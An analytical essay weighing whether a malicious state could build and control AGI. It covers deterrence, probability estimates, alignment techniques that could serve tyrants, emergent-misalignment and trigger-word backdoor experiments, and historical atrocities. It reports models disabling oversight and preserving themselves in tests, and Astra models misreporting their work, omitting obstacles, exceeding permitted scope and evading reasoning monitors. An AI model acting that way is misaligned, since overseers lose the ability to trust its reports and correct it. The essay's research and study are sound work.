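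Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would prevent a state with AGI from dominating a nuclear-armed rival. The state would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The strike would require thousands of things to go right the first time, with no chance to rehearse. Even a very good missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in with a shipment of drugs. The rival could meanwhile build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide submarines in a lake. Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear bombs. He also expects delays between an AGI coming up with a weapon and an army being able to use it, because people would still have to build factories and settle thousands of practical questions.

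Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view of AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a state that got AGI seven months early would still be learning to use it when its rivals got theirs.

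Their argument is weakest for AI research itself, where coding agents already do much of the engineering and a company can use a new system the day it is built. Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AGI capable of highly effective mind control, though he considers that fanciful. Rendall and colleagues reply that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a good reason to avoid confidence, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail.

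Even if Fearon is right, he has shown only that nuclear powers are hard to conquer. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have much less protection, and a regime's own citizens would have none. A dictatorship could use AGI to make its rule at home permanent without dominating other countries, and plotters who took over the American government would control its nuclear arsenal.

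If he is right that a short lead confers little power, it matters less who builds AGI first and more who has it within the next few years. A malicious state is much more likely to be among the first few than to be the first, but it would then face rivals with AGI of their own.

### A range

The inputs in this table are judgements, all made on the assumption that somebody builds AGI within about ten years. If it takes longer, today's positions are a weaker guide to who will build it first.

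| Who builds AGI first | Chance | Chance that its controllers use it to impose an ideology or permanent rule by force | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer | 5–20% | 30–70% | 1.5–14% |
| An American developer | 80–95% | 1–5% | 1–4% |
| Anyone else | Up to 1% | Up to 100% | Up to 1% |

A Chinese developer is unlikely to build AGI first because the Americans have led for nearly four years and have far more computing power. A war, a long American pause or an unexpected discovery could change who leads, so the estimate is not lower still. The 30 to 70 per cent covers two steps, the Party taking control of the AGI and then using it to make its rule permanent or to impose it on others. For an American developer, the 1 to 5 per cent covers a successful coup or a government that turns on its citizens. We have no past cases from which to calculate that figure.

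The total chance that a malicious state builds AGI first is roughly 3 to 20 per cent. Either end of the range would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so a figure somewhat below 10 per cent is more plausible. This estimate depends heavily on whether entrenching one-party rule inside China counts as malicious. If only forcing it on other countries counted, the 30 to 70 per cent estimate might fall to 5 to 20 per cent, and the total to about 1 to 9 per cent.

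The estimate should rise if a Chinese model led on private tests over a wide range of subjects, since success on public tests has misled people before, or if Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing their models and pool their chips in a state project. Large exports of advanced chips or the theft of a leading model's weights should also raise it, as should an American slowdown much longer than the American lead if China did not slow down too. In the United States, the worst sign would be a president or chief executive gaining sole control of the most capable system, with no outsider able to check whom it obeys. Better protection of model weights, independent searches for hidden loyalties, and a Chinese lag that grew to a year or more would lower the estimate.

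## Whether the developer can make AGI serve its aims

A regime can rule through AGI only if the AGI obeys it, while loss of control occurs only if the AGI does not obey its developer. The catastrophe we should expect therefore depends more on how well developers can control AGI than on any other factor.

Suppose a malicious state builds the first AGI in 100 imaginary cases, and a company with ordinary aims builds it in another 100. If developers keep control one time in ten, the state and the company each lose control in 90 cases. In the other 10, the state sets up a tyranny and the company gets a system that works, so it makes little difference overall which of them builds it. If developers keep control nine times in ten, the state sets up 90 tyrannies and the company gets 90 working systems. When the state builds AGI, better control only replaces loss of control with tyranny, and whether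 that is an improvement depends on which catastrophe is worse.

### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a dilemma, because misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, and the people who direct aligned AGI may use it to take power from everyone else. They think both risks are serious but neither catastrophe is certain.

The argument for the first risk is that instrumental convergence would lead AGI to seek power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that trying to get it has downsides. On this view, an AGI with the goal of curing malaria might do better to run experiments than to overthrow governments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the overthrow would have only minor downsides for a sufficiently superior AGI, which could run the experiments at the same time. They add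 that more resources are always useful for a goal such as maximising pleasure, unlike the goal of having fun tonight.

Another objection is that AGI may not pursue any goal consistently. Training may leave it with competing habits, each triggered by particular situations, as seems true of much human behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system must be able to plan to count as AGI, and a planner would notice that power is useful. Even habits could include seizing power if similar behaviour had been rewarded in training. But they concede that a system made of habits, or one with limited goals, may be less likely to act in extreme ways. Misaligned AGI might therefore do harm without taking over.

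The argument for the second risk looks simpler. The philosopher Simon Friederich says that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this depends on whose wishes the AGI follows. An AGI that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would have no outsiders to sacrifice. But a dictatorship has no reason to build such an AGI, and could retrain one if it acquired it.

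An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse, and far more capable than people, could probably defend itself against retraining. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want AGI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. A dictator could use that corrigibility to give it his own goals.

### Techniques that could help a tyrant

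Some alignment techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Constitutional AI works similarly but uses feedback from another AI. Either method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to help a secret police force. The Anthropic researchers who introduced constitutional AI in 2022 acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

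In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. Anyone who can make a model more honest this way can also make it less honest. The method requires access to this activity, so ordinary customers can't use it, but the developer can, and so can a thief who has copied the weights.

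Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both families plausibly help would-be tyrants, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a machine that doesn't do what they ask. Safeguards against misuse are also much easier to remove than to build. A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, and a government that controls the developer can order that training.

They are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This research doesn't directly give the developer new ways to choose the system's goals. It could still help a dictatorship that already had the AGI it wanted, by making that AGI harder for dissidents to trick. They also favour methods that limit what a system can do even if it is trying to get around its overseers.

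Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that alignment work should stop. They point out that many political measures, such as slowing races and requiring outside inspections, reduce both risks. Their case for the trade-off is plausible, but they call it speculative and do not estimate how much any technique adds to the danger. A technique that greatly reduced the chance of extinction but slightly helped would-be tyrants would still be worth having.

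### Do intentions matter if control fails?

Yudkowsky claims that a designer's intentions don't matter without a technical solution. This claim is most convincing if the AGI escapes early and its goals have little to do with what anyone wants.

The developer's intentions can matter more if the failure comes later or is less complete. A developer who wants to sell medical advice has little reason to connect its AGI to weapons, but a regime that wants to conquer its neighbours has good reason to. If both systems then stop obeying, the regime's system already controls weapons. This difference is not reliable, since frightened governments with ordinary aims may also give AI control of their weapons, but a developer's aims still affect how much power it gives the system before anything goes wrong.

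The goal a developer intends may also affect the goal the AGI ends up with. An AGI that slightly misunderstands an order to make people happy might act very differently from one that slightly misunderstands an order to punish unbelievers. The second might keep people alive to punish them. In his examples, Yudkowsky assumes that a small error in any goal leads to a world without people. He may be right about many errors, but the assumption needs an argument for each kind of goal.

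### Partial control

Control can also work for some purposes and fail for others, or work for several years and then fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partially aligned AGI might obey well enough to help with a single catastrophic act and still be likely to escape later.

Repression probably requires less control over AGI than most legitimate uses do. A hospital can't rely on a system that misreads one scan in twenty, but a secret police force may not care if one arrest in twenty is a mistake, and the fear that random arrests cause may even help it. Reading messages, recognising faces and drawing up lists are separate, routine tasks that officials can check and redo. Conquering a nuclear-armed rival with an unreliable system is much harder. If Fearon is right that a disarming strike needs thousands of things to go right the first time, a regime with partial control would be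 more dangerous to its own citizens than to other great powers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its developer's current goals, while a dynamically aligned one continues to share them when they change. If a ruler orders his AGI to defeat a neighbouring country and decides a year later to make peace, a statically aligned AGI might carry on with the war and treat him as an obstacle. Even so, it would have served his aims for a year, which is long enough to kill a great many people.

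A regime that depended on AGI would also find it harder to survive losing control of it later. Once a dictator has replaced his soldiers and officials with AI, there may be nobody left who can run the ministries or fight the machines. The population would then suffer tyranny and then the loss of control, an outcome forecasters will miss if they treat the two dangers as alternatives.

Small failures could have the opposite effect if they came early. Rulers who expect their generals to betray them might respond to an AGI that exceeded its orders by cutting off its access to weapons before it could do much harm.

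### Competent extremists

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if the al-Qaeda programmers were brilliant enough to solve the technical problem. To get that far, they would have to distrust their own first ideas, find the mistakes in existing research and recheck everything. He supposes that they might be equally cautious about morality, because they would be terrified of ruining the future of Islam through an error they couldn't see.

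In a conversation Yudkowsky imagines, one programmer asks the others what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't listen. He might accept only advice that he would also give to the programmers. They end up close to Yudkowsky's own proposal of following what a wiser humanity would want, partly because they expect wiser people to see the light of Islam.

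Yudkowsky says only that we might "postulate" this, not that competent extremists would really reason this way. Past weapons programmes give little reason to expect it. Under the Nazis, German engineers learned from years of failed tests to question their designs, and they built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Concentration camp prisoners assembled it, and historians commonly estimate that more people died making the rocket than in its attacks. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1953, while the Gulag was still running. Sergei Korolev, the designer who later put the first satellite into orbit for the Soviet government, had been a prisoner in the Gulag.

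Andrei Sakharov is a better example for Yudkowsky, because his case shows that an engineer's doubts are of limited help if someone else decides how to use what he has built. Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began to worry about the fallout from tests, and became the country's best-known dissident. The government kept the bomb, removed him from secret work, and later sent him into internal exile.

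Doctrine can damage technical work too. The Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists because they were Jewish, and Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. But Stalin's government wanted a bomb so badly that it largely let its nuclear physicists use theories that some party philosophers attacked. A regime can give its experts freedom on the technical questions their work depends on while still forbidding them to challenge the party.

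Alignment may demand a kind of caution that rocketry didn't, because engineers can learn from a rocket that explodes but may not survive their first serious failure with a superintelligence. They would also have to decide exactly what they wanted the world to look like, which might expose disagreements that slogans had hidden and lead some extremists to doubt their cause. However, a state could avoid most of this work by copying someone else's solution. Researchers publish many alignment techniques, and a state could steal others. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies much less to a team that copies a method for controlling a superintelligence than to the team that discovers it.

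### Does ideological training make control harder?

A state that trains its AGI to spread propaganda and inform on citizens might make it less trustworthy in general. Experiments on narrow training give this idea some support. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes work first released in February 2025. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the model's answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

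The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time in tests, as expected. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, it also declared that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. On a set of eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

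They then varied the training to find the cause of the effect. It did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when users had openly asked for it, for example for a security lesson. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and it also became misaligned, especially when questions resembled the training examples. They also produced a model that behaved badly only when a particular word appeared, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

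If this carried over to AGI, a ministry that taught its system to deceive the public might get one that also deceived the ministry. The ministry might avoid this by presenting the deception as a legitimate service to the state, just as the security lesson gave the insecure code an innocent purpose. This is a guess, since the experiments tested insecure code and not political loyalty.

The effect also varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 sentences. Only two of the 12 models showed a clear effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two models were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended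 to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early prevented the broad misalignment and preserved at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work after testing one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley's team had selected its eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 6 per cent.

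*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Dickson that found misalignment rates well under 1 per cent in open models. Dickson also found some misalignment after the educational version of the training, so an innocent explanation may not protect a model completely. Together, the experiments suggest that harmful training can weaken control and that a careful developer can often detect or prevent the damage, though a regime in a hurry might do neither.

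**Censorship in current models.** Chinese companies already make their models follow a political line on many subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere, and that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of the refusals the study counted weren't censorship, because the model had only said that it didn't know the person.

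*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and on 20 harmless topics for comparison. It counted an error message from DeepSeek's service in place of an answer as one kind of censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) instead used 30 questions on each sensitive topic, of the sort an ordinary user might ask, and an automatic classifier to decide whether each answer was censored.

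Refusals like these are mostly evidence that developers can get what they want on subjects they have listed in advance. A separate filter that blocks answers doesn't change the model's own tendencies, so it shouldn't cause emergent misalignment. Training the model itself to mislead people is more likely to have side effects.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a possible side effect of political training. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant political details to some requests. Without such details, 19 per cent of the model's code was vulnerable to attack, compared with about 27 per cent when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have caused the increase by accident, as in emergent misalignment, but its tests couldn't establish the cause.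 The company sells protection against attacks on software, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

None of this research tested AGI. A chatbot that says it would enslave humanity has not tried to do so, and Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### How well the strongest models follow instructions

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) judged the evidence overall to be "concerning but inconclusive". It found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system does what its developer literally rewarded instead of what the developer meant. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race but drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points.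 Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power.

A dictator would have the same trouble with rewards. If he rewarded his AGI for reducing the number of recorded protests, it might falsify the records. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that by 2025, advanced models had tried to disable their oversight or preserve themselves during tests. They add that researchers can't be sure how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects what goes on inside it.

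OpenAI's recent experience shows that it is still hard to keep a model within its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users about its work. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the company reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad plans before a model acts on them, so the decline gives them less warning.

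OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it was permitted to do without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

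Part of the explanation may be another improvement in the model, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Every developer will face this trade-off, because an AGI that stops at each obstacle is of little use, but one that never stops may ignore its owner's limits. A regime that wanted ruthless results would be tempted to accept that risk.

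OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after establishing stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It still had not solved the problem of making its models serve its aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception," and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that the new models omit obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In early tests they were also easier to persuade to break their rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. The company has built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models and can stop them.

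Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's conclusion that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better during the test than in actual use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading people who monitor its reasoning, and Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the situations where it matters most. He thinks that, for now, monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

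These reports count against Caplan's view that AI serves its creators because they designed it to. OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers in the world, trained a model that it couldn't keep within its instructions reliably enough to sell. But the reports are also evidence that developers have some control. OpenAI noticed the problem and held the model back, and in most of the failures it described, the model overreached while trying to finish an assigned task rather than pursuing a plan of its own. The main unknown is whether this would still be true of a system much more capable than its overseers.

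### A range for control

The chance that the first developer of AGI keeps control of it might reasonably be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, though this range is a judgement. Control means that the AGI obeys for long enough to carry out the developer's main plans, even if it stops obeying years later. Somebody who expects superintelligence to follow AGI within months should choose a figure near the low end, because developers would have little time to correct mistakes that models are increasingly able to hide. The high end is reasonable if progress is expected to be slower, with many small failures that developers can study and repair.

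A malicious state might be worse than a careful company at making AGI serve its aims. Its engineers may be afraid to report failures, it has fewer outside critics, and training an AGI for repression may have side effects. But a ruler who fears coups has a strong motive to check whom his AGI obeys, and if he had no close rival, he could spend longer checking than a company with impatient investors. No good evidence shows which of these effects is larger, so the fairest starting point is to use the same range of estimates for both.

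## What ideological states have done with power

If a malicious state builds AGI and keeps control of it, the outcome depends on what its rulers want and how far they will go to get it. No government has ever held as much power as AGI would give it, so the nearest evidence is how ideological states have behaved when they had almost complete control over their own people, and sometimes over their neighbours.

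### The worst atrocities since 1800

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the worst killing in modern history was done by ideologues. They define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty in a doctrine, hatred of an enemy group, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. All three parts matter. A Nazi who thought his racial theories might be wrong could still change his mind, and a bigot who rejects violence does much less damage.

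Althaus and colleagues counted 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, and 266 million deaths in all. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68 per cent. The researchers judge that fanaticism was among the most important causes of eight of the ten. The eight include the regimes of Stalin and Mao, three entries for the Second World War, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah's followers fought China's imperial government. The two exceptions are the First World War, which they blame mainly on competition between great powers, and King Leopold II's Congo, where the main motive was greed.

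They also divided the deaths by type of government and by motive, counting only events with more than 500,000 deaths. In their terms, an authoritarian state concentrates power in a leader or party but tolerates some private life, while a totalitarian state tries to control nearly everything, including what people believe.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian states | 153 million | 60% |
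| Authoritarian states | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | Under 8 million | Under 3% |
| Fanatics, under any type of government | 174 million | 69% |
| People with other motives | 40 million | 16% |

All these numbers are rough. Althaus and colleagues put the Taiping Rebellion's toll at over 20 million and think only about half the victims died from direct violence. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 million and 200 million.

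The same team chose the events, estimated the tolls and judged the motives, and its members say they are not historians. But their main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful cases. The Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly account for over 100 million deaths, and few people would deny that ideology mattered in all four. A more serious weakness is the very small number of cases. Hitler, Stalin and Mao also lived at the same time, and each came to power after a war or the collapse of an empire.

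### Conquerors, famines and liberal powers

A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that people commit atrocities without much ideology. His examples were the Mongols, who wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil, and European colonisers, who would have fought for land and wealth whatever they believed. In his view, the common cause was that one side was far stronger than the other, and ideology was incidental.

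One author replied that Genghis Khan may have believed that heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. The reader found this weak, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The author's better reply was that a large imbalance of power can also bring peace. The United States was far stronger than any other country from about 1990 to 2015, and states fought few wars with each other in those years. On this view, the outcome depends on the values of whoever holds the power.

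The American example supports the author less than it seems to, because Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads and the United States never had a decisive advantage over it. Leopold's Congo also supports the reader. Belgium had a parliament, but Leopold ruled the Congo as his personal property, and millions of people died there so that he could sell rubber and ivory. Someone who gained the same unchecked power through AGI could do terrible things with it without being a fanatic.

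Starting the list in 1800 also helps the case against fanaticism. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, according to Althaus and colleagues, but mostly before then. Adjusting for the smaller population of earlier times would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven.

Another objection is that Althaus and colleagues leave out accidental famines, because they want to learn what rulers do on purpose. They argue that as technology improves, fewer people will die from accidents and nature, and what powerful people want will matter more. This is a good reason to study malice separately, but a comparison of malice with carelessness also needs the excluded deaths. They exclude about 30 million from Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million from famines in British India. If we add both to their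 253 million deaths from the larger events, and blame ideology only for the Chinese famine, the fanatics' share falls slightly, from 69 to about 66 per cent, but nearly a fifth of all the deaths are then unintended.

The low figure for democracies depends partly on which governments are blamed for which deaths. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States. The United States also backed coups in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. The anti-communism of the time may itself have been fanatical, and the democracies that acted on it may have been violating their own principles, but a communist could say the same about Stalin. If liberal governments can become fanatical when they are frightened, a liberal constitution is not a complete protection. Counting the Indonesian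 deaths against democracies would raise their share by less than half a percentage point. Counting the famines in India, which took place under a government that Indians could not vote out, would raise it much more.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao's government merged China's farms into huge communes and took millions of farmers from the fields to make steel in small furnaces. It also ordered farmers to plough very deep and to plant seedlings very close together, and many of the crowded seedlings died. Close planting drew on the theories of Lysenko, Stalin's favoured agronomist, who wrongly taught that plants of the same species do not compete with one another.

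During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who reported record harvests won praise, while those who reported failures risked their careers or worse. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, nearly twice the 200 million it later admitted. It then used the false reports to set how much grain villages owed the state, and went on exporting grain while villagers starved.

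In the summer of 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. In Xinyang, a district where about a million people died, officials blocked the roads and intercepted letters to stop news of the famine from getting out. The famine was at its worst in 1960, the year after Peng warned Mao.

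Althaus and colleagues put the death toll of China's Great Leap Forward famine at around 30 million and attribute it to delusional theories about farming rather than a plan to kill. Other estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million or more. The historian Frank Dikötter, who gives the highest of these, thinks at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings, torture or summary execution. He also cites a 1959 remark by Mao about letting half the people die so that the rest could eat. Other scholars think Mao meant cancelling half of his industrial projects.

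Under the counting rule, the beatings and executions count as malicious, but most of the other deaths don't, because Mao wanted larger harvests. This was neglect rather than ignorance from late 1959, when he had good reason to know that people were starving and continued anyway.

The Great Leap Forward is therefore mostly evidence about careless development, though by an ideological state rather than a company. It also killed far more people than some of Mao's deliberate persecutions. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* estimates that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died in the worst years of the Cultural Revolution, mostly through repression by the authorities. The famine killed roughly twenty times as many. An assessment limited to what a regime would do to its enemies would therefore leave out the harm it might do to its supporters by mistake.

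Careless developers with ordinary aims also hide bad news, but their critics can usually repeat it without being killed. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Fear like that of the officials in Xinyang might make a malicious state worse than a careful company at controlling AGI, although a single famine is too little evidence to say by how much.

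A ruler with AGI might avoid Mao's mistake, since he could use it to check harvests from satellite images instead of asking officials. But he would then rely on the AGI to report accurately, including about itself.

### Ideology and scientific competence

Althaus and colleagues argue that dogmatism puts fanatics at a disadvantage because it slows their science. One of their examples is the Nazi nuclear programme, which they say failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates who led a movement called German physics, attacked relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish inventions. In 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching these theories.

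The movement had little effect on the nuclear programme. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared Heisenberg a year later, and Heisenberg became one of the programme's leading scientists. He and his colleagues used the forbidden physics freely. The historian Mark Walker gives more weight to the German army's decision in early 1942 not to pay for an industrial effort, after it concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. The scientists had also wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for their reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water from a single factory in Norway.

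Nazi ideology did more harm by driving scientists away. Lise Meitner helped lead the Berlin research that led to the discovery of nuclear fission, but had to flee Germany in July 1938, five months before her colleagues obtained the decisive result. Many refugee scientists worked on the Allied bomb.

Soviet biology suffered much more directly. The government was short of food, and Lysenko promised to improve crops quickly. His rejection of genetics also suited party doctrine. His most distinguished opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, starved to death in prison in 1943. At a meeting in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had personally edited. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and Soviet biology did not begin to recover until the mid-1960s.

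Party philosophers planned a similar meeting for physics in 1949, but the government called it off. According to a well-known story, the head of the nuclear project told Stalin's police chief that without relativity and quantum mechanics there would be no bomb. That August the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of an American design that spies had obtained. Soviet engineers also began their rocket programme by copying the V-2, but by 1957 they had tested the first intercontinental missile. Althaus and colleagues accept that fanatical regimes can do such work, sometimes by stealing technology they can't invent themselves.

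A ruler can easily tell whether a bomb works, but he will find it harder to judge a farming method if he depends on reports from people who are afraid of him. This difference may explain why Stalin protected his physicists and not his geneticists. A state building AGI can measure whether its system writes good software or breaks into networks, so ideology need not prevent it from building a very capable one. It is harder to judge whether the system will still obey once it is powerful, and the ruler may again depend on the reports of frightened people. An ideological state could therefore build a very capable AGI that it can't reliably control.

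Althaus and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI that has to please a fanatical owner might learn to repeat his doctrine while privately reasoning from the facts, as his engineers do. This AI would be more useful to him than one that believed the doctrine, but he would have taught it to deceive him.

### Nuclear restraint

Stalin had nuclear weapons from August 1949 until his death in March 1953, and Mao had them from October 1964 until he died in September 1976. Neither used them. In 1957 Mao alarmed other communist leaders by saying that even if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would survive and become socialist. Yet when China tested its first bomb, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has kept that promise. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, but both governments stopped short of a larger war.

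Deterrence is enough to explain most of this restraint. By 1953 the United States had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and many more ways of delivering them. China's arsenal under Mao was tiny compared with either superpower's. A first strike would have been suicidal for either regime. Their restraint is still some evidence that rulers willing to sacrifice millions of other people were not willing to risk their own destruction.

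Deterrence can't fully explain why states have held back from using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nine years without using them, though its enemy had none. The United States showed the same restraint in Vietnam. Other countries' reactions, the difficulty of finding a useful target and moral revulsion may all have contributed. But the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war is the United States, a democracy, which dropped them on Japan when Japan had none.

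Chemical weapons are a better test of what happens without deterrence, because several states had them and faced both strong and weak opponents. Fascist Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia. Japan used poison gas many times in China, whose armies could not retaliate, but largely avoided using it against the Americans, who could. Nazi Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agents and never used them in battle, probably in part because it feared Allied retaliation, but it murdered people in its camps with poison gas. The Soviet Union built a vast arsenal of biological weapons, from which anthrax once escaped by accident, and is not known to have used it in a war against a major power. Most of these states held back only against opponents that could retaliate.

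The record of nuclear restraint by such regimes is also short. Stalin and Mao had the bomb for a little over 15 years between them, and North Korea has had it for 20. If such a regime had a 3 per cent chance of using it in any given year, there would still be about a one in three chance of no use in those 35 years or so. Over a century, the same yearly risk would make the chance of use about 95 per cent. A dictatorship that AGI had made permanent would have many years in which to use its weapons.

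A decisive advantage would remove deterrence between states, though if James Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, AGI may not give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear power. Losing that deterrence would matter less to a regime's own citizens, who can't deter the regime even now. Most of Stalin's and Mao's victims were Soviet and Chinese citizens, and nuclear weapons had nothing to do with their deaths. The main limits on the killing were the regimes' need for workers, soldiers and officials, and the fear of a revolt within the party. AGI could weaken all of these limits.

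A ruler who no longer had anyone to fear would not necessarily become kinder, though some people hope so. Leader Maynard argues that perpetrators usually justify mass killing as a matter of security, so a regime that felt completely safe might have less reason to kill. But Stalin had already defeated every serious rival when he began the Great Purge of 1937, and he went on finding enemies. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier essay by Althaus, discusses the same hope and quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who says we have no reason to assume that a head of state with very bad values will "end up being nice" once he is powerful.

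### What states do with AI now

Governments already use AI for repression, though on a far smaller scale than the cases above. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones in a system that flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the police's app in 2019 and found that the behaviour it flagged as suspicious included using too much electricity and avoiding one's own front door. Researchers estimate that the authorities detained a million or more people there, most of them Muslims. Moscow's police have used face recognition in the metro to detain people on their way to protests. Chinese chatbots also have political censorship built in, which is a milder form of repression but affects many more people.

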